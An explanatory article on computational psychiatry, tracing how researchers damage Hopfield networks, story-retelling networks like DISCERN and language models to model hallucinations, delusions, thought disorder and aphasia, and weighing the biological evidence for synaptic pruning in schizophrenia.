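# Damaged and Mistuned Neural Networks as Models of Psychiatric Disorders, and What They Teach About AI Failures

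## What does it mean to damage a neural network and compare the result to a symptom?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Since 1987 researchers have deliberately damaged or mistuned such networks and compared the resulting errors with symptoms of psychiatric or neurological disorders, especially schizophrenia. They hope to learn which faults in a brain could cause symptoms such as hallucinations or incoherent speech. More recently they have begun to damage large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The results also interest engineers, because these models can fail even when nobody has damaged them.

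*A review on neural network models of schizophrenia and autism spectrum disorder* (Lanillos, Oliva and colleagues, 2020) traces the psychiatric work back to Ralph Hoffman, a Yale psychiatrist who in 1987 overloaded a small memory network with more patterns than it could hold. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a small network that read words, and its errors resembled those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. In the 2010s this kind of modelling became part of a larger field, computational psychiatry. *Understanding mental health through computers* (Castro Martínez and Santamaría-García, 2023) describes that field as an outgrowth of computational neuroscience that puts the mechanisms of mental disorder into mathematical terms. Researchers moved to language models in the 2020s. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that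 the early networks were too small and had learned too little language to stand in for a real patient.

### Units, weights and language models

A unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it came through, and adds up the products. It then passes the sum through a curve. In many of the classic models the curve is

activity = 1 / (1 + e^−(gain × input + bias))

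which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The bias shifts the curve sideways and the gain sets its steepness. With a bias of 0 and a gain of 1, an input of 2 gives an activity of 0.88 and an input of −2 gives 0.12. Halve the gain and the two values become 0.73 and 0.27. The unit still responds differently to the two inputs, only less sharply.

The weights store what the network has learned, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Activity is the values that the units take while the network processes one input. During training, a program presents an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment.

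In the simplest networks, activity runs one way, from input to output. A recurrent network also feeds its activity back into itself, so its state at one moment depends on its state a moment earlier. This lets it carry information through a sequence. Activity can also circulate until it settles into a pattern that reproduces itself, called an attractor. In a memory network, each attractor should be a stored memory, which the network can complete from a fragment. An attractor that matches nothing the network was trained on is called parasitic.

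A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the preceding text it can use, called the context, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She stirred her coffee with a", the token "spoon" might get 0.8, "pencil" 0.01 and "cathedral" almost 0. A program picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A long answer takes thousands of such steps, and an odd choice early on becomes part of the context for every later step. The parts that researchers remove belong to a stack of layers. Each layer usually has an attention mechanism and a feed-forward network. The attention mechanism consists of several parallel "heads" and moves information between positions in the context, while the feed-forward network processes each position separately.

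Unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model, a reply depends only on the weights, the context and the random draw. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, derive a simple test from this, which is to start a new conversation with nothing carried over. If an abnormal state disappears, it depended on the context; if it persists, it is in the weights.

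### The clinical words

A clinical hallucination is a perception with no external stimulus, such as when a man alone in a silent room hears a voice discussing him. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with conviction despite clear evidence to the contrary. *Deficits in nominal reference identify thought disordered speech* gives the example "I have 1,000 children".

Formal thought disorder is a disturbance in how speech is organized, rather than in its content. When asked "How are you?", one patient in *The linguistics of schizophrenia* began, "To relate to people about new-found talk about statistical ideology". Clinicians distinguish derailment, a jump between unrelated ideas, from tangentiality, a steady drift away from the topic. According to *What is schizophrenia*, this kind of disorganization affects about half of patients with schizophrenia, and clinicians have to infer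 it from speech because nobody can observe thinking directly. *How to Elicit Thought Disorder During Clinical Interviews* advises them to ask for clarification when a statement makes no sense. The disorder is less likely if the patient then answers well and more likely if the patient drifts further. Many patients with badly disorganized speech report little awareness of it.

Formal thought disorder is the most convenient psychotic symptom to model because clinicians rate it from speech, and a network can produce speech. A hallucination, by contrast, is an experience, so anyone who reports one in a network must first decide which pattern of activity represents it. A critic can dispute that decision without disputing any of the results.

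Confabulation is a false memory or explanation that a person gives without intent to deceive. StatPearls, a medical reference work, repeats the old description "honest lying". The magazine Brain & Life describes a woman who mistook a hospital for a house and believed that her grown son was a hungry little boy. Writers on AI sometimes use the word "confabulation" for a language model's fluent false statements, which most people call hallucinations. "Fabricated answer" is a safer term, because "hallucination" implies perception, which the model lacks, and how closely these statements resemble confabulation is an open question.

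"AI psychosis" is a different subject, because the phrase refers to people whose delusions begin or worsen during long conversations with chatbots, not to the state of the machine. Aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury or disease, is a neurological condition rather than a psychiatric one, but most of the recent studies that damage language models use it as their standard of comparison.

### Faults, and what they stand for

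A perturbation is any deliberate change to a working network. The main kinds, with the brain change that modellers usually have in mind, are these:

| Perturbation | What the researcher does | What it stands for in a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Removal (a lesion) | Sets the weights or activity of some part to zero | Tissue lost to a stroke or an injury |
| Pruning | Deletes connections by a rule, such as the weakest or the longest first | Excessive loss of synapses around adolescence |
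| Noise | Adds random values to the signals between units | Disturbed communication between brain regions |
| Changed gain | Flattens or steepens the response of units | Abnormal dopamine activity in the prefrontal cortex |
| Weakened input | Scales down the signal from outside the network | Degenerated connections from the temporal to the frontal lobe |
| Altered learning | Raises the learning rate, or adds learning during recall | Excess dopamine |
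| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to a language model's activity | At most, a shift of state in intact tissue; no settled counterpart |

Some of these pairings have better support than others. Lanillos and colleagues present a fair case for pruning: healthy brains also lose synapses between adolescence and early adulthood, schizophrenia tends to appear in the same years, and the prefrontal cortex of patients shows reduced metabolism. They list no biological evidence for Hoffman's overloaded memory. Nor does calling a parameter dopamine show that it works like dopamine. The table includes two different versions, since one group of modellers lowered the gain to represent too little dopamine and others strengthened learning to represent too much.

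Teufel and Fletcher (2016), in *The promises and pitfalls of applying computational models*, ask modellers to state what a model is for and which of its parts represent which parts of reality. Their cautionary example is predictive coding, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its own input. Two such models can be mathematically equivalent yet, in some respects, map the terms of their equations onto the brain in opposite ways. A good fit to the data therefore doesn't show which mapping is right.

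Removal can be partial or complete. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, chose one table of weights in one layer and set each weight in it to 0 with probability *s*. At *s* = 0.25, a table of a million weights loses about 250,000 of them, and at *s* = 1 it loses them all. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared silencing a component by forcing its output to zero with scrambling it by overwriting its weights with random numbers. They included scrambling because injured tissue may stay alive and active but work badly.

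Steering leaves the weights intact. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) takes the average activity at one layer while the model reads transcripts of patients with a given type of aphasia, subtracts the average for healthy speakers, and adds a multiple of the difference back in while the model writes. Because the difference comes from samples of human speech, this method pushes the model towards a way of speaking that someone has already recorded. It does not test whether any particular breakdown would produce that way of speaking.

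### From a fault to a symptom, and back

The experiment starts with a healthy network that does the task reasonably well, because a network that never learned to tell a story cannot lose that ability. As Schulz and Scheuber point out, a researcher can keep an exact copy of the undamaged network and run it under the same conditions, whereas nobody can go back and examine a patient as he was before he fell ill. If token selection is random, the researcher has to run both copies many times.

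The modeller then introduces a fault, and should have a reason for choosing it before seeing what it does. Lanillos and colleagues want the fault to be realistic given known pathology. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search without this requirement, in which a program switched off attention heads in order of their individual effect until a classifier, trained largely on patients' transcripts, judged the output aphasic. The program reached this target in 38 of 42 settings. This is a reasonable way to map a language model, but it is weak evidence about brain injury, because the program would have accepted any set of heads that, when switched off, produced output judged aphasic.

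Next, the researcher should record all of the network's errors. Roll and colleagues checked each response for 21 possible symptoms, such as unclear meaning or a repetition loop, and the rates of all 21 make up a symptom profile. If a researcher checked for only one symptom, a network that produced mostly garbage and a little patient-like speech might seem to match a patient. Some of the garbage has no clinical name, so *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* adds a category of "model scrambles" for endless loops, stray brackets and similar output. Human experts had previously put the output of earlier lesioning methods in that category.

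Patients must be scored the same way as the networks. Roll and colleagues applied their checklist to 6,000 samples from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with and without aphasia, so that they could compare machine and human profiles on the same scale.

The last comparison is with other faults of equal severity, and it is the easiest to get wrong. Any network gets worse with enough damage, and patients do worse than healthy people on many tasks, so a decline alone matches almost any disorder. Wang and colleagues compared the loss of components linked to a type of aphasia with the loss of an equal number chosen at random. That control is necessary but may not be enough, because losing heavily used components does more harm than losing random ones, and what looks like a different kind of failure may only be a more severe one. Roll and colleagues compared damage to attention with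 damage to feed-forward parts at the same layer and severity, and the symptom profiles differed even after the two were also matched for total number of symptoms. Schulz and Scheuber suggest also checking that abilities unrelated to the symptom survive.

Unlike Hoffman's networks, language models are trained on text that contains many descriptions of patients. When GPT-4 read a story about a traumatic event and then scored high on an anxiety questionnaire, it may have just continued the text as a human writer would. Schulz and Scheuber note that damaging a model has an advantage over giving it a story. The intact and damaged copies receive the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain a difference between them. Steering has only part of this advantage, because the steering direction may represent a character that the model learned from text.

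If a fault is plausible, and it reproduces the profile seen in patients while other faults of equal severity do not, then it is sufficient for the symptom in that network under the conditions tested. This does not show that patients have the fault, because several faults can produce the same symptom and researchers have simulated a few of them at best. Cutting a lamp's cord makes it go dark, but most dark lamps have intact cords. Uli Grasemann, a computer scientist who simulated schizophrenic storytelling, said in Live Science's *Schizophrenic Simulation*, "You can't really prove anything with a computer model like this."

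Choosing between rival explanations requires a case in which they predict different things. Schulz and Scheuber take theirs from animal research. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades the standard explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. But passivity might instead be the default response to prolonged shock, which an animal with control learns to suppress. Both accounts fit every shock experiment until a group led by José Amat silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending their shocks by turning a wheel. If passivity has to be learned, these rats should have escaped normally later, because they had control over their shocks. But in a new escape task a day later, they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which is what the second account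 predicts. Such tests are rare for machines. Of the 43 published studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited, three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none settled the matter.

A model also gains some support when it makes a prediction that is later confirmed. David Plaut and Marlene Behrmann built a network that recognized both faces and words, and used it to predict a specific pattern of difficulties in people who have lost the ability to recognize faces and in people who have lost the ability to read. Teufel and Fletcher report that tests of patients then confirmed the pattern. Conversely, if a network implements a theory faithfully and the symptom does not appear, the proposed fault is not sufficient to cause it, at least under the network's assumptions.

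Engineers who damage a language model to find out what a component does face a related problem. Removing the component can push the rest of the model into states that never occurred in training, so some errors may come from that disruption rather than from the loss of the component's normal contribution. Roll and colleagues therefore treat a lesion as a stress test of the whole model and do not infer the component's normal function from the damage.

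## How can a damaged memory network produce hallucinations and fixed beliefs?

Most early models of psychosis start from a kind of memory network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. The network recalls a whole memory from a fragment by settling into a stored pattern. Hoffman and Dobscha (1989), in *Cortical Pruning and the Development of Schizophrenia*, illustrate this with the sentence in which the American spy Nathan Hale regretted having only one life to give for his country. A person who knows the sentence thinks of Hale at once, much as a Hopfield network would, while a conventional computer given only the sentence must search its records one by one to find the speaker. The modellers propose that in a hallucination or a delusion, the brain settles into a pattern that doesn't fit the present input.

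### Recall as settling

Each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1), and every unit connects to every other. To store a set of patterns, a program goes through all pairs of units. A pattern in which the two units have the same value raises the weight between them, and a pattern in which they differ lowers it. This is a version of Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb and usually summed up as "cells that fire together wire together". For N units,

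w_ij = (1/N) × Σ ξ_i ξ_j

where ξ_i is the value of unit i in a pattern and the sum runs over all the patterns. The weight is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself.

Recall begins with a cue, which is a full set of values, some of them wrong. The program picks a unit and adds up the input it receives from the others,

h_i = Σ w_ij s_j

where s_j is the present value of unit j. If the sum is positive, the program turns the unit on, and if it is negative, off. Then it picks another unit, and it goes on until nothing changes any more.

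The process always comes to an end, and Hopfield's way of showing this was to give every state of the network an energy:

E = −½ Σ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

The energy is low when units joined by a positive weight agree and units joined by a negative weight differ. Each time a unit changes its value under the rule above, the energy drops by twice the size of that unit's input. Because the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually reach an attractor, a state where no single change would lower the energy. People often picture this as a ball rolling into the nearest hollow in a landscape. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states from which the network settles into that attractor.

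Eight units are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the network stores these three patterns:

- `++++----`
- `++--++--`
- `+-+-+-+-`

Units 1 and 2 agree in two patterns and differ in one, so the weight between them is (1 + 1 − 1)/8, or 1/8. Units 1 and 8 differ in all three, so the weight between them is −3/8. When the network is in the state `++++----`, every unit that is on receives an input of 5/8 and every unit that is off receives −5/8, so no unit changes. The other two stored patterns are equally stable.

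Taking the majority value of each unit across the three patterns gives `+++-+---`, a state the network was never taught. In this state, the inputs to unit 2 from the other seven units, in eighths, are 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 3 + 1 = 1. The total is positive, so unit 2 stays on. Units 1 and 8, on which all three patterns agree, receive 9/8 and −9/8. Each remaining unit receives 1/8 in the direction of its present value, which is barely enough to hold it. Since every unit keeps its value, the state is a parasitic attractor.

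| State | What it is | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| `++++----` | Stored pattern | −2.5 |
| `+++-+---` | Majority vote, never taught | −1.5 |
| `+++-----` | Cue lying between the two | −1.25 |

The cue in the last row differs from the stored pattern only in unit 4 and from the majority vote only in unit 5. Both units receive a positive input, so whichever the program updates first turns on. The network recalls the stored pattern if that is unit 4 and settles into the parasitic attractor if it is unit 5. The network has 14 attractors: the three stored patterns, their mirror images with every sign reversed, and eight majority mixtures like the one above.

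This network is undamaged, so a parasitic attractor is not in itself a sign of a fault. But a fault can change how often the network ends up in one and how hard it is to get out again. If noise sometimes makes units act against their input, the network tends to escape from shallow hollows and remain in deep ones. Hoffman and Dobscha compare this to shaking a box of blocks until they pack tightly.

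### Too many memories, or too few connections

A large Hopfield network can store roughly 0.14 random patterns per unit. Beyond that, the patterns interfere so much that recall collapses. In *Computer simulations of neural information processing and the schizophrenia-mania dichotomy*, Hoffman (1987) pushed a network past its capacity and got misperceptions, loose associations and parasitic states that determined its later activity. When he instead made the units behave more randomly, the breakdown looked to him more like mania. Lanillos and colleagues explain that he used parasitic attractors to account for two kinds of symptom. If such an attractor only diverts the network's path, the result is like a patient's sense that an outside force is directing his thoughts. If the network settles there, the result is like a hallucination or a delusion.

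Overload had no biological evidence behind it, but a network can also come too close to its limit by losing connections, and that gave Hoffman a more plausible fault. He and Steven Dobscha arranged 100 units in a 10 × 10 grid, stored nine random patterns, and then cut connections by a rule that took account of both weight and distance:

cut the connection if |weight| < p × distance

The weights in this version ran from −9 to 9. With p at 0.6, a connection eight grid steps long survived only if its weight had a magnitude of at least 4.8, while one three steps long needed only 1.8. Raising p removed more connections. The rule spares short, strong connections, on the theory that connections in a growing brain compete and the weak ones die off.

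They built ten networks with different values of p and tested each one 18 times, starting from each memory with either 20 or 33 of the 100 units reversed. Recall stayed good until pruning had removed about 80% of the total wiring length. Beyond that point, the networks often ended in states far from the right memory. The share of connections lost was somewhat lower than 80%, because the rule prunes long connections most heavily. Nearly all the failures came from the more ambiguous cues, which had 33 units reversed. Heavily pruned networks that started with 20 units reversed usually still reached the right memory.

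In 80% of the bad outcomes, different parts of the grid had settled into pieces of different memories. Hoffman and Dobscha likened this to how some patients fuse unrelated images when they look at an inkblot. They counted any matching block of at least 12 units as a piece, because two random grids share a block that large only about 5% of the time. But an end state could match any of nine memories or their mirror images, so some of the smallest pieces are probably coincidences. The largest piece, at 87 units, is too big to be one.

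The three most heavily pruned networks also developed "parasitic foci", patches averaging 30 units that locked into the same untaught pattern on different runs, whatever the rest of the grid was doing. These patches are meant to explain hallucinations. Each has definite content, acts independently of its surroundings and corresponds to no past experience, so a person with one might experience an image that is both involuntary and alien. If a large patch governed beliefs, those beliefs would persist despite contrary evidence, as delusions do.

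Hoffman and Dobscha didn't compare their pruning rule with cutting the same number of connections at random, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it matters which connections are cut or only how many. The result about ambiguous cues is more useful, because it suggests a role for medication. A drug that made the system require clearer input before settling could suppress symptoms without repairing any connections.

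### Words heard in silence

The grid stored random patterns, so a parasitic patch had no meaning. In 1997 Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan, a fellow psychiatrist at Yale, published a model that turned a stream of simulated speech sounds into words, so its errors were words too. The network kept a copy of its internal activity from the previous step as a working memory. It was trained on grammatical sentences and learned to predict what sort of word would come next. After "John chases", for instance, a listener expects something that can run away. Such predictions let the network identify words even when the researchers corrupted the sounds. The researchers then deleted the weakest connections in the working memory and counted how many words the network got right and how many it reported during pauses, when there was no input. They called the words reported during pauses hallucinations.

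Moderate pruning improved the network's word recognition until about 65% of the working-memory connections were gone. After that its performance fell, and it began to report words in the silences. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Developmentally Reduced Synaptic Connectivity* (McGlashan and Hoffman, 2000) restated the same results in terms of synapses lost. Word detection improved up to a loss of 30% and got worse above 35%, and hallucinations appeared above 40%. The conversion assumes that a connection's strength is proportional to the number of synapses in it, so deleting many weak connections removes few synapses. The converted figures are close to the 30–40% of synapses that the healthy prefrontal cortex loses between childhood and adulthood, but this agreement depends on that assumption.

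Two further results make this a better model than the grid. When Hoffman and McGlashan deleted whole units instead of connections, a small loss again improved performance, but even a large loss produced no words in silence. This comparison between two faults, which the earlier experiment lacked, suggests that the symptom depends on how the network is damaged as well as on how much. The researchers also stopped the hallucinations by changing the bias of the working-memory units to make them less excitable, but the errors in recognizing speech remained. Antipsychotic drugs similarly often quiet the voices but do little for cognitive problems.

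In *Mechanisms of Hallucinations*, a letter about the 1997 paper, the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg objected that the network's hallucinations were single words that came after external speech, whereas patients usually hear whole phrases or sentences, often with no speech to set them off. He preferred an explanation based on how the brain handles movement. When the brain issues a command to move, it also sends a copy to its sensory systems, which can then discount the consequences. Feinberg proposed that thoughts carry a similar tag, and that a person whose tags fail will mistake his own thoughts for someone else's voice. This would also explain why some patients believe that other people are putting thoughts into their heads, which a fault in speech perception does not easily explain. In *Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan Reply*, Hoffman and McGlashan conceded that a network of 148 units was too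 simple to produce more than isolated words, but defended it for making testable predictions.

One of these was that people who hear voices should also have trouble following ordinary speech, because the same distorted expectations cause both. *Selective Speech Perception Alterations in Schizophrenic Patients Reporting Hallucinated "Voices"* (Hoffman, Rapaport and colleagues, 1999) tested 24 patients who had recently heard voices, 21 who had not, and 26 healthy people. The participants repeated a story aloud while listening to it through a babble of other voices. With low or moderate babble, the patients who heard voices caught fewer words and made more serious errors than the other patients. They also did worse at repeating long sentences, a task in which grammar helps memory. The two groups of patients performed alike on a test of attention that used plain tones, so a general lack of concentration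 doesn't explain the difference. Hallucinated voices drowning out the story don't explain it either, because only one patient reported hearing any during the task.

This is good evidence that hearing voices goes together with a problem in processing speech. It is much weaker evidence for pruning, because any fault that distorted the network's expectations could have led to the same prediction. Hoffman and McGlashan (2006) faced this difficulty in *Using a Speech Perception Neural Network Computer Simulation*. They could make the network produce words in silence either by pruning it or by altering its units' responses to imitate excess dopamine. The network whose errors best matched those of real patients was heavily pruned and adjusted in the direction of too little dopamine. Hoffman and McGlashan concluded that lost connections are the primary fault and that the dopamine changes are the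 brain's attempt to compensate. They may be right, but a model with two adjustable faults can fit the data more easily than a model with one. Hoffman later compared pruning with seven other faults in DISCERN, a larger network that retells stories.

### When memory survives

In the pruned networks, hallucinations come with poor recall. Lanillos and colleagues point out that this is a problem because some patients hallucinate but remember well. Many people with schizophrenia have memory deficits, but the severity of those deficits doesn't reliably predict the severity of their hallucinations. A good model should therefore be able to produce hallucinations without severely impairing memory.

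David Horn and Eytan Ruppin found a way to do this by starting from a different theory of the disease. The psychiatrist Janice Stevens had proposed that in schizophrenia some neurons in the temporal lobe degenerate, and that the frontal lobe, which has lost part of its input, responds by growing new connections. Horn and Ruppin (1995), in *Compensatory Mechanisms in an Attractor Neural Network Model of Schizophrenia*, treated a patch of frontal cortex as a variant of the Hopfield network whose units are either active (1) or silent (0). The input to a unit is

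h_i = c × Σ w_ij s_j + e × ξ_i

The first term comes from the other units in the patch, and c scales the strength of these internal connections. The second term is the cue from the temporal lobe, with strength e. A unit becomes active with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(h_i − θ)/T))

where θ is a fixed threshold and T is the noise level. (The e at the start of this formula is the mathematical constant, as in the earlier formula for a unit's activity.) With a large T, units fire more or less at random, and with a small one they follow their input closely.

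In *A Neural Model of Delusions and Hallucinations in Schizophrenia*, Ruppin, Reggia and Horn give the healthy network an input strength of 0.035, an internal strength of 1 and a noise level of 0.005. With these settings, it retrieves the cued pattern, and without a cue it stays at a low level of random activity. Weakening the input makes retrieval fail. More noise or stronger internal connections restore it, up to a point, and the two work better together than either does alone. Random activity and the units' influence on each other help a cue that has become too weak to trigger retrieval by itself.

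If the noise or the internal strength rises far enough, a chance fluctuation can push the network into one of its memories without a cue. Recall still works when there is a cue, which answers the objection about memory, but the same changes that preserve recall also cause these false retrievals. Unlike the parasitic foci in Hoffman's grid, the retrieved patterns are memories the network learned.

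So far the intruding memory could be any of those stored, whereas a patient's delusions and voices tend to return to a few themes. To explain this, the modellers let the network go on learning while it recalled. If two units had both been steadily active over the last several steps, the connection between them became slightly stronger:

w_ij(new) = w_ij(old) + (γ/N)(S_i − p)(S_j − p)

Here S_i is 1 if unit i has been active throughout those steps and 0 if it has been silent throughout, p is the proportion of units active in a typical memory, and γ is the learning rate, which the modellers set at 0.0025. Each time the network drifts into a memory, the rule deepens that memory's basin, making the network more likely to drift there again. Over several hundred trials, the spontaneous retrievals narrowed to one or two of the stored patterns. This feedback is the most convincing account of a fixed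 idea in any of these models, because it explains how a belief could strengthen without new evidence for it. When the modellers kept the learning rule but the network retrieved nothing spontaneously, no pattern came to dominate.

After a few hundred more trials, the network collapsed into a blend of all its memories and could retrieve nothing. Ruppin and colleagues compare this to the course of the illness in many patients, whose hallucinations and delusions fade over the years while apathy and withdrawal get worse. They also suggest that it explains why treatment works more slowly when it begins late, since by then the dominant basin is deep. Both comparisons came after the fact, but the group also made riskier predictions. They predicted that brains examined after death should show more signs of compensating growth in patients who had recently been psychotic, and that many different events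 in daily life should be able to trigger a patient's dominant delusion or voice.

Loss of input also causes hallucinations in people who have no psychosis. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost much of their sight see detailed images of faces, figures or patterns, and usually know they are not real. David Reichert, Peggy Seriès and Amos Storkey modelled the syndrome in papers of 2010 and 2013 with a deep Boltzmann machine, a relative of the Hopfield network that has several layers of random units and can generate images like those it was trained on. After training the network, the researchers removed its visual input. They also made each unit more excitable when it became too quiet, to keep its average activity steady. In time the network became active again without input, and when the researchers translated the activity of its upper layers back into pictures, they found shapes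 like the ones it had learned.

As in Horn and Ruppin's model, a network that loses its input makes itself more excitable to compensate and ends up producing its own content. The case for this mechanism is stronger in blindness, because these patients have clearly lost visual input, while the degeneration of temporal-lobe connections in schizophrenia is a hypothesis. But people with Charles Bonnet syndrome seldom become deluded, so spontaneous images do not by themselves explain why a patient with schizophrenia believes his voices are real. Other researchers have looked for the explanation in how the brain weighs expectation against evidence.

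### Too deep or too shallow?

Horn and Ruppin's network goes wrong when a basin becomes too deep, but Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist at Oxford, and his colleagues have argued that basins become too shallow in schizophrenia. Their networks imitate real neurons more closely than Horn and Ruppin's does. The units send brief electrical pulses at partly random times and influence each other through simulated versions of particular chemical receptors. A short-term memory in such a network is a group of neurons that keep each other firing after the stimulus has gone.

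One of those receptors, the NMDA receptor, appears to be underactive in schizophrenia. According to the abstract of a talk on this theory, *Instability in attractor neural network dynamics and schizophrenia*, weaker NMDA currents should make the basins shallower, so that ordinary random firing or a passing distraction can knock the network out of its current state. A person whose prefrontal cortex worked this way would be easily distracted and lose track of what they were doing. These problems are common in schizophrenia, and the parasitic-attractor models hardly address them.

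To explain hallucinations, Rolls and his colleagues also suppose that inhibition is weak. Some neurons normally use the chemical GABA to suppress the activity of others. When this inhibition is weak, the network's quiet state becomes unstable too, and random firing can tip it into an active pattern with no stimulus. They also doubt that parasitic attractors matter much in real brains, because these arise mainly in networks whose units are simply on or off, as in the eight-unit example, and much less in networks whose units can respond in degrees, as neurons do.

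That is a serious objection to Hoffman's grid, but less so to Horn and Ruppin's network, which falls into its real memories. Shallow basins can explain a stray thought or a snatch of a voice, but they explain delusions less well. Someone who has believed for ten years that his neighbours are poisoning him does not seem to have an unstable memory state. Both views may be correct for different parts of the brain or different stages of the illness. Continued learning could connect them, if an unstable network kept falling into the same pattern until that pattern became its deepest. Researchers could test the two views against each other by checking whether a distraction interrupts a patient's delusional thinking as easily as it interrupts his short-term memory.

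### Do patients lose too many synapses?

Pruning has attracted more biological research than the other faults. By 2000, McGlashan and Hoffman could cite several findings in its favour. In patients examined after death, neurons in the prefrontal cortex had smaller branches and fewer of the small spines on which many synapses sit. The tissue between the neurons had shrunk, although the neurons had not died in large numbers. Brain scans showed that teenagers whose schizophrenia had begun in childhood lost grey matter faster than healthy teenagers.

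The evidence about timing was weaker. The idea that people lose synapses in adolescence came largely from a postmortem study of brains by the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher. Feinberg pointed out that the study had only one data point between the ages of 12 and 30. He had no reason to play the evidence down, because he had been the first to suggest that schizophrenia results from a fault in this process. Hoffman and McGlashan agreed that the human data were limited and cited a study that had found a similar decline in monkeys around puberty.

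Genetic research later suggested a possible mechanism. In 2016 Aswin Sekar and colleagues traced part of the inherited risk of schizophrenia to variants of the gene for complement component 4, an immune protein. Variants that led to more of one form of the protein in the brain carried more risk, and in mice the protein helped remove synapses during development. The effect on any one person's risk is small. In 2019 Carl Sellgren and colleagues made cells resembling microglia, the brain's immune cells, from the blood of patients and healthy people. In a dish, the patients' cells engulfed more synaptic material. In 2020 Ellis Onwordi and colleagues scanned living patients with a tracer that binds to a protein found in synapses, and measured lower levels of the protein in the patients' frontal cortex than in that of healthy volunteers.

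As of 2026, the evidence is fairly good that many patients have fewer synapses, or less of the proteins that mark them, in parts of the frontal cortex. The evidence that excessive pruning is the cause is less direct. An adult could have few synapses because the brain removed too many in adolescence, formed too few in early childhood, or lost them after the illness began. McGlashan and Hoffman allowed for too few synapses forming early on as well as for aggressive pruning, since either could leave a brain with few enough for symptoms to appear. Measuring the same people repeatedly from before they fall ill could separate these possibilities, but it would not show that the missing synapses cause the voices. In the models, whether synapse loss produces voices depends on which connections disappear and how the remaining ones adjust, and a scan that estimates synapse density across a whole region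 cannot detect either.

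## Which fault best reproduces the way patients retell a story?

Hoffman showed with pruned networks that lost connections can make a network report words in silence, but some other fault might match patients better. Hoffman, Grasemann and colleagues tested eight faults in a network that retells stories (*Using computational patients to evaluate illness mechanisms in schizophrenia*, 2011). They also had 37 patients and 20 healthy people retell stories, and looked for the fault that produced errors most like the patients'. A fault in learning, which they called hyperlearning, matched the patients better than lost connections or any of the other faults.

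### How DISCERN retells a story

Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, designed the network, DISCERN, as a chain of small networks that each do one part of the job. In *A Subsymbolic Model of Complex Story Understanding*, Fidelman, Miikkulainen and Hoffman (2005) describe a version they extended partly for use in schizophrenia research. Its stories consist of scripts, which are stock sequences of events. The airline script, for example, runs from check-in through security and the flight to leaving the plane. In one story, Bob flies to Chicago and then plants a bomb at an airport. In another, John takes a similar flight and then meets Mary, who is good to him.

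A story passes through seven modules:

1. The lexicon turns each word into a pattern of activity. The patterns develop during training and reflect how the network's stories use the word. All characters share one "person" pattern, and a short tag tells them apart.
2. The sentence parser takes in the words one at a time and sorts them into roles, such as who acted, what they did and where they went.
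3. The story parser takes in the sentences and fills out a form for the current script. The form for Bob's flight holds the airline script, Bob, a jet, Chicago, a long flight and a coach seat. This module also gives the whole story one of three emotions: positive, neutral or negative.
4. The memory encoder compresses the forms into a code.
5. The episodic memory stores each form together with its code and the story's emotion.
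6. The story generator produces the story again, sentence by sentence, from what it retrieves.
7. The sentence generator turns each of those sentences back into words.

The memory encoder is a network with a narrow middle layer that learns to reproduce its own input. Everything has to pass through the narrow layer, so the activity there becomes a compressed version of the input. The encoder starts with a story's last script and works backwards:

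code for script k = compress(form for script k, code for script k + 1)

The code for the first script therefore stands for the whole story, and the code for the last one stands only for the ending.

At each step, the story generator produces a sentence and a cue, made up of an emotion and a code, that determines what it retrieves next. The memory returns the entry closest to the cue. In the middle of a script, the cue retrieves the same entry, and at the end it changes to retrieve the next one. If the cue is slightly wrong, it may be closest to an entry from another story. The generator then continues from that entry in good sentences, which a clinician would call derailment in a person.

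The undamaged 2005 version got 99.6% of its words right. When a cue fitted Bob's story and John's equally well, the network produced the one that matched its current emotional setting, much as people in a good mood tend to recall happy events.

That version learned nine stories. To compare the faults, the researchers used 28, according to Discover's *Does. Not. Compute*. Half were simple first-person accounts of ordinary life, such as one by a doctor who works in New York and likes the job. The other half were third-person crime stories, such as one about Tony, a gangster who works in Chicago. In both kinds, someone has an occupation and works in a city, so a network that stores all the stories in the same connections has to distinguish them by their details.

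### The rival faults

Hoffman and colleagues took their eight faults from theories about working memory, word meaning, prediction error and dopamine. In the abstract of their 2004 grant from the NIH, the US agency for medical research, they predicted that loss of connections in the story-processing modules would produce derailment, reduced speech and fixed false stories. They expected noise to cause wrong words and reduced speech, but not derailment or delusions. Miikkulainen later confirmed, in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Researchers at U. of Texas and Yale Use Computers to Simulate Schizophrenia*, that the team had expected pruning, the loss of connections, to perform best.

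IEEE Spectrum's *Schizophrenic Computer Points to New Theory of Disease* (2011) reports that the researchers then cut connections in the story generator, whose internal activity serves as a working memory for the story so far, but the results disappointed them. They tried other faults, including distorted working memory and an overactive semantic memory, the store of word meanings (Grasemann, Hoffman and colleagues, *Evaluating computational models of language disturbance in schizophrenia*). After seven faults, they still had not produced a retelling that sounded like a patient's.

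Uli Grasemann, then Miikkulainen's graduate student, next trained the story generator for longer, giving the extra training more weight than the original. The network began to tell stories that sounded like a patient's, and the extra training became the eighth fault.

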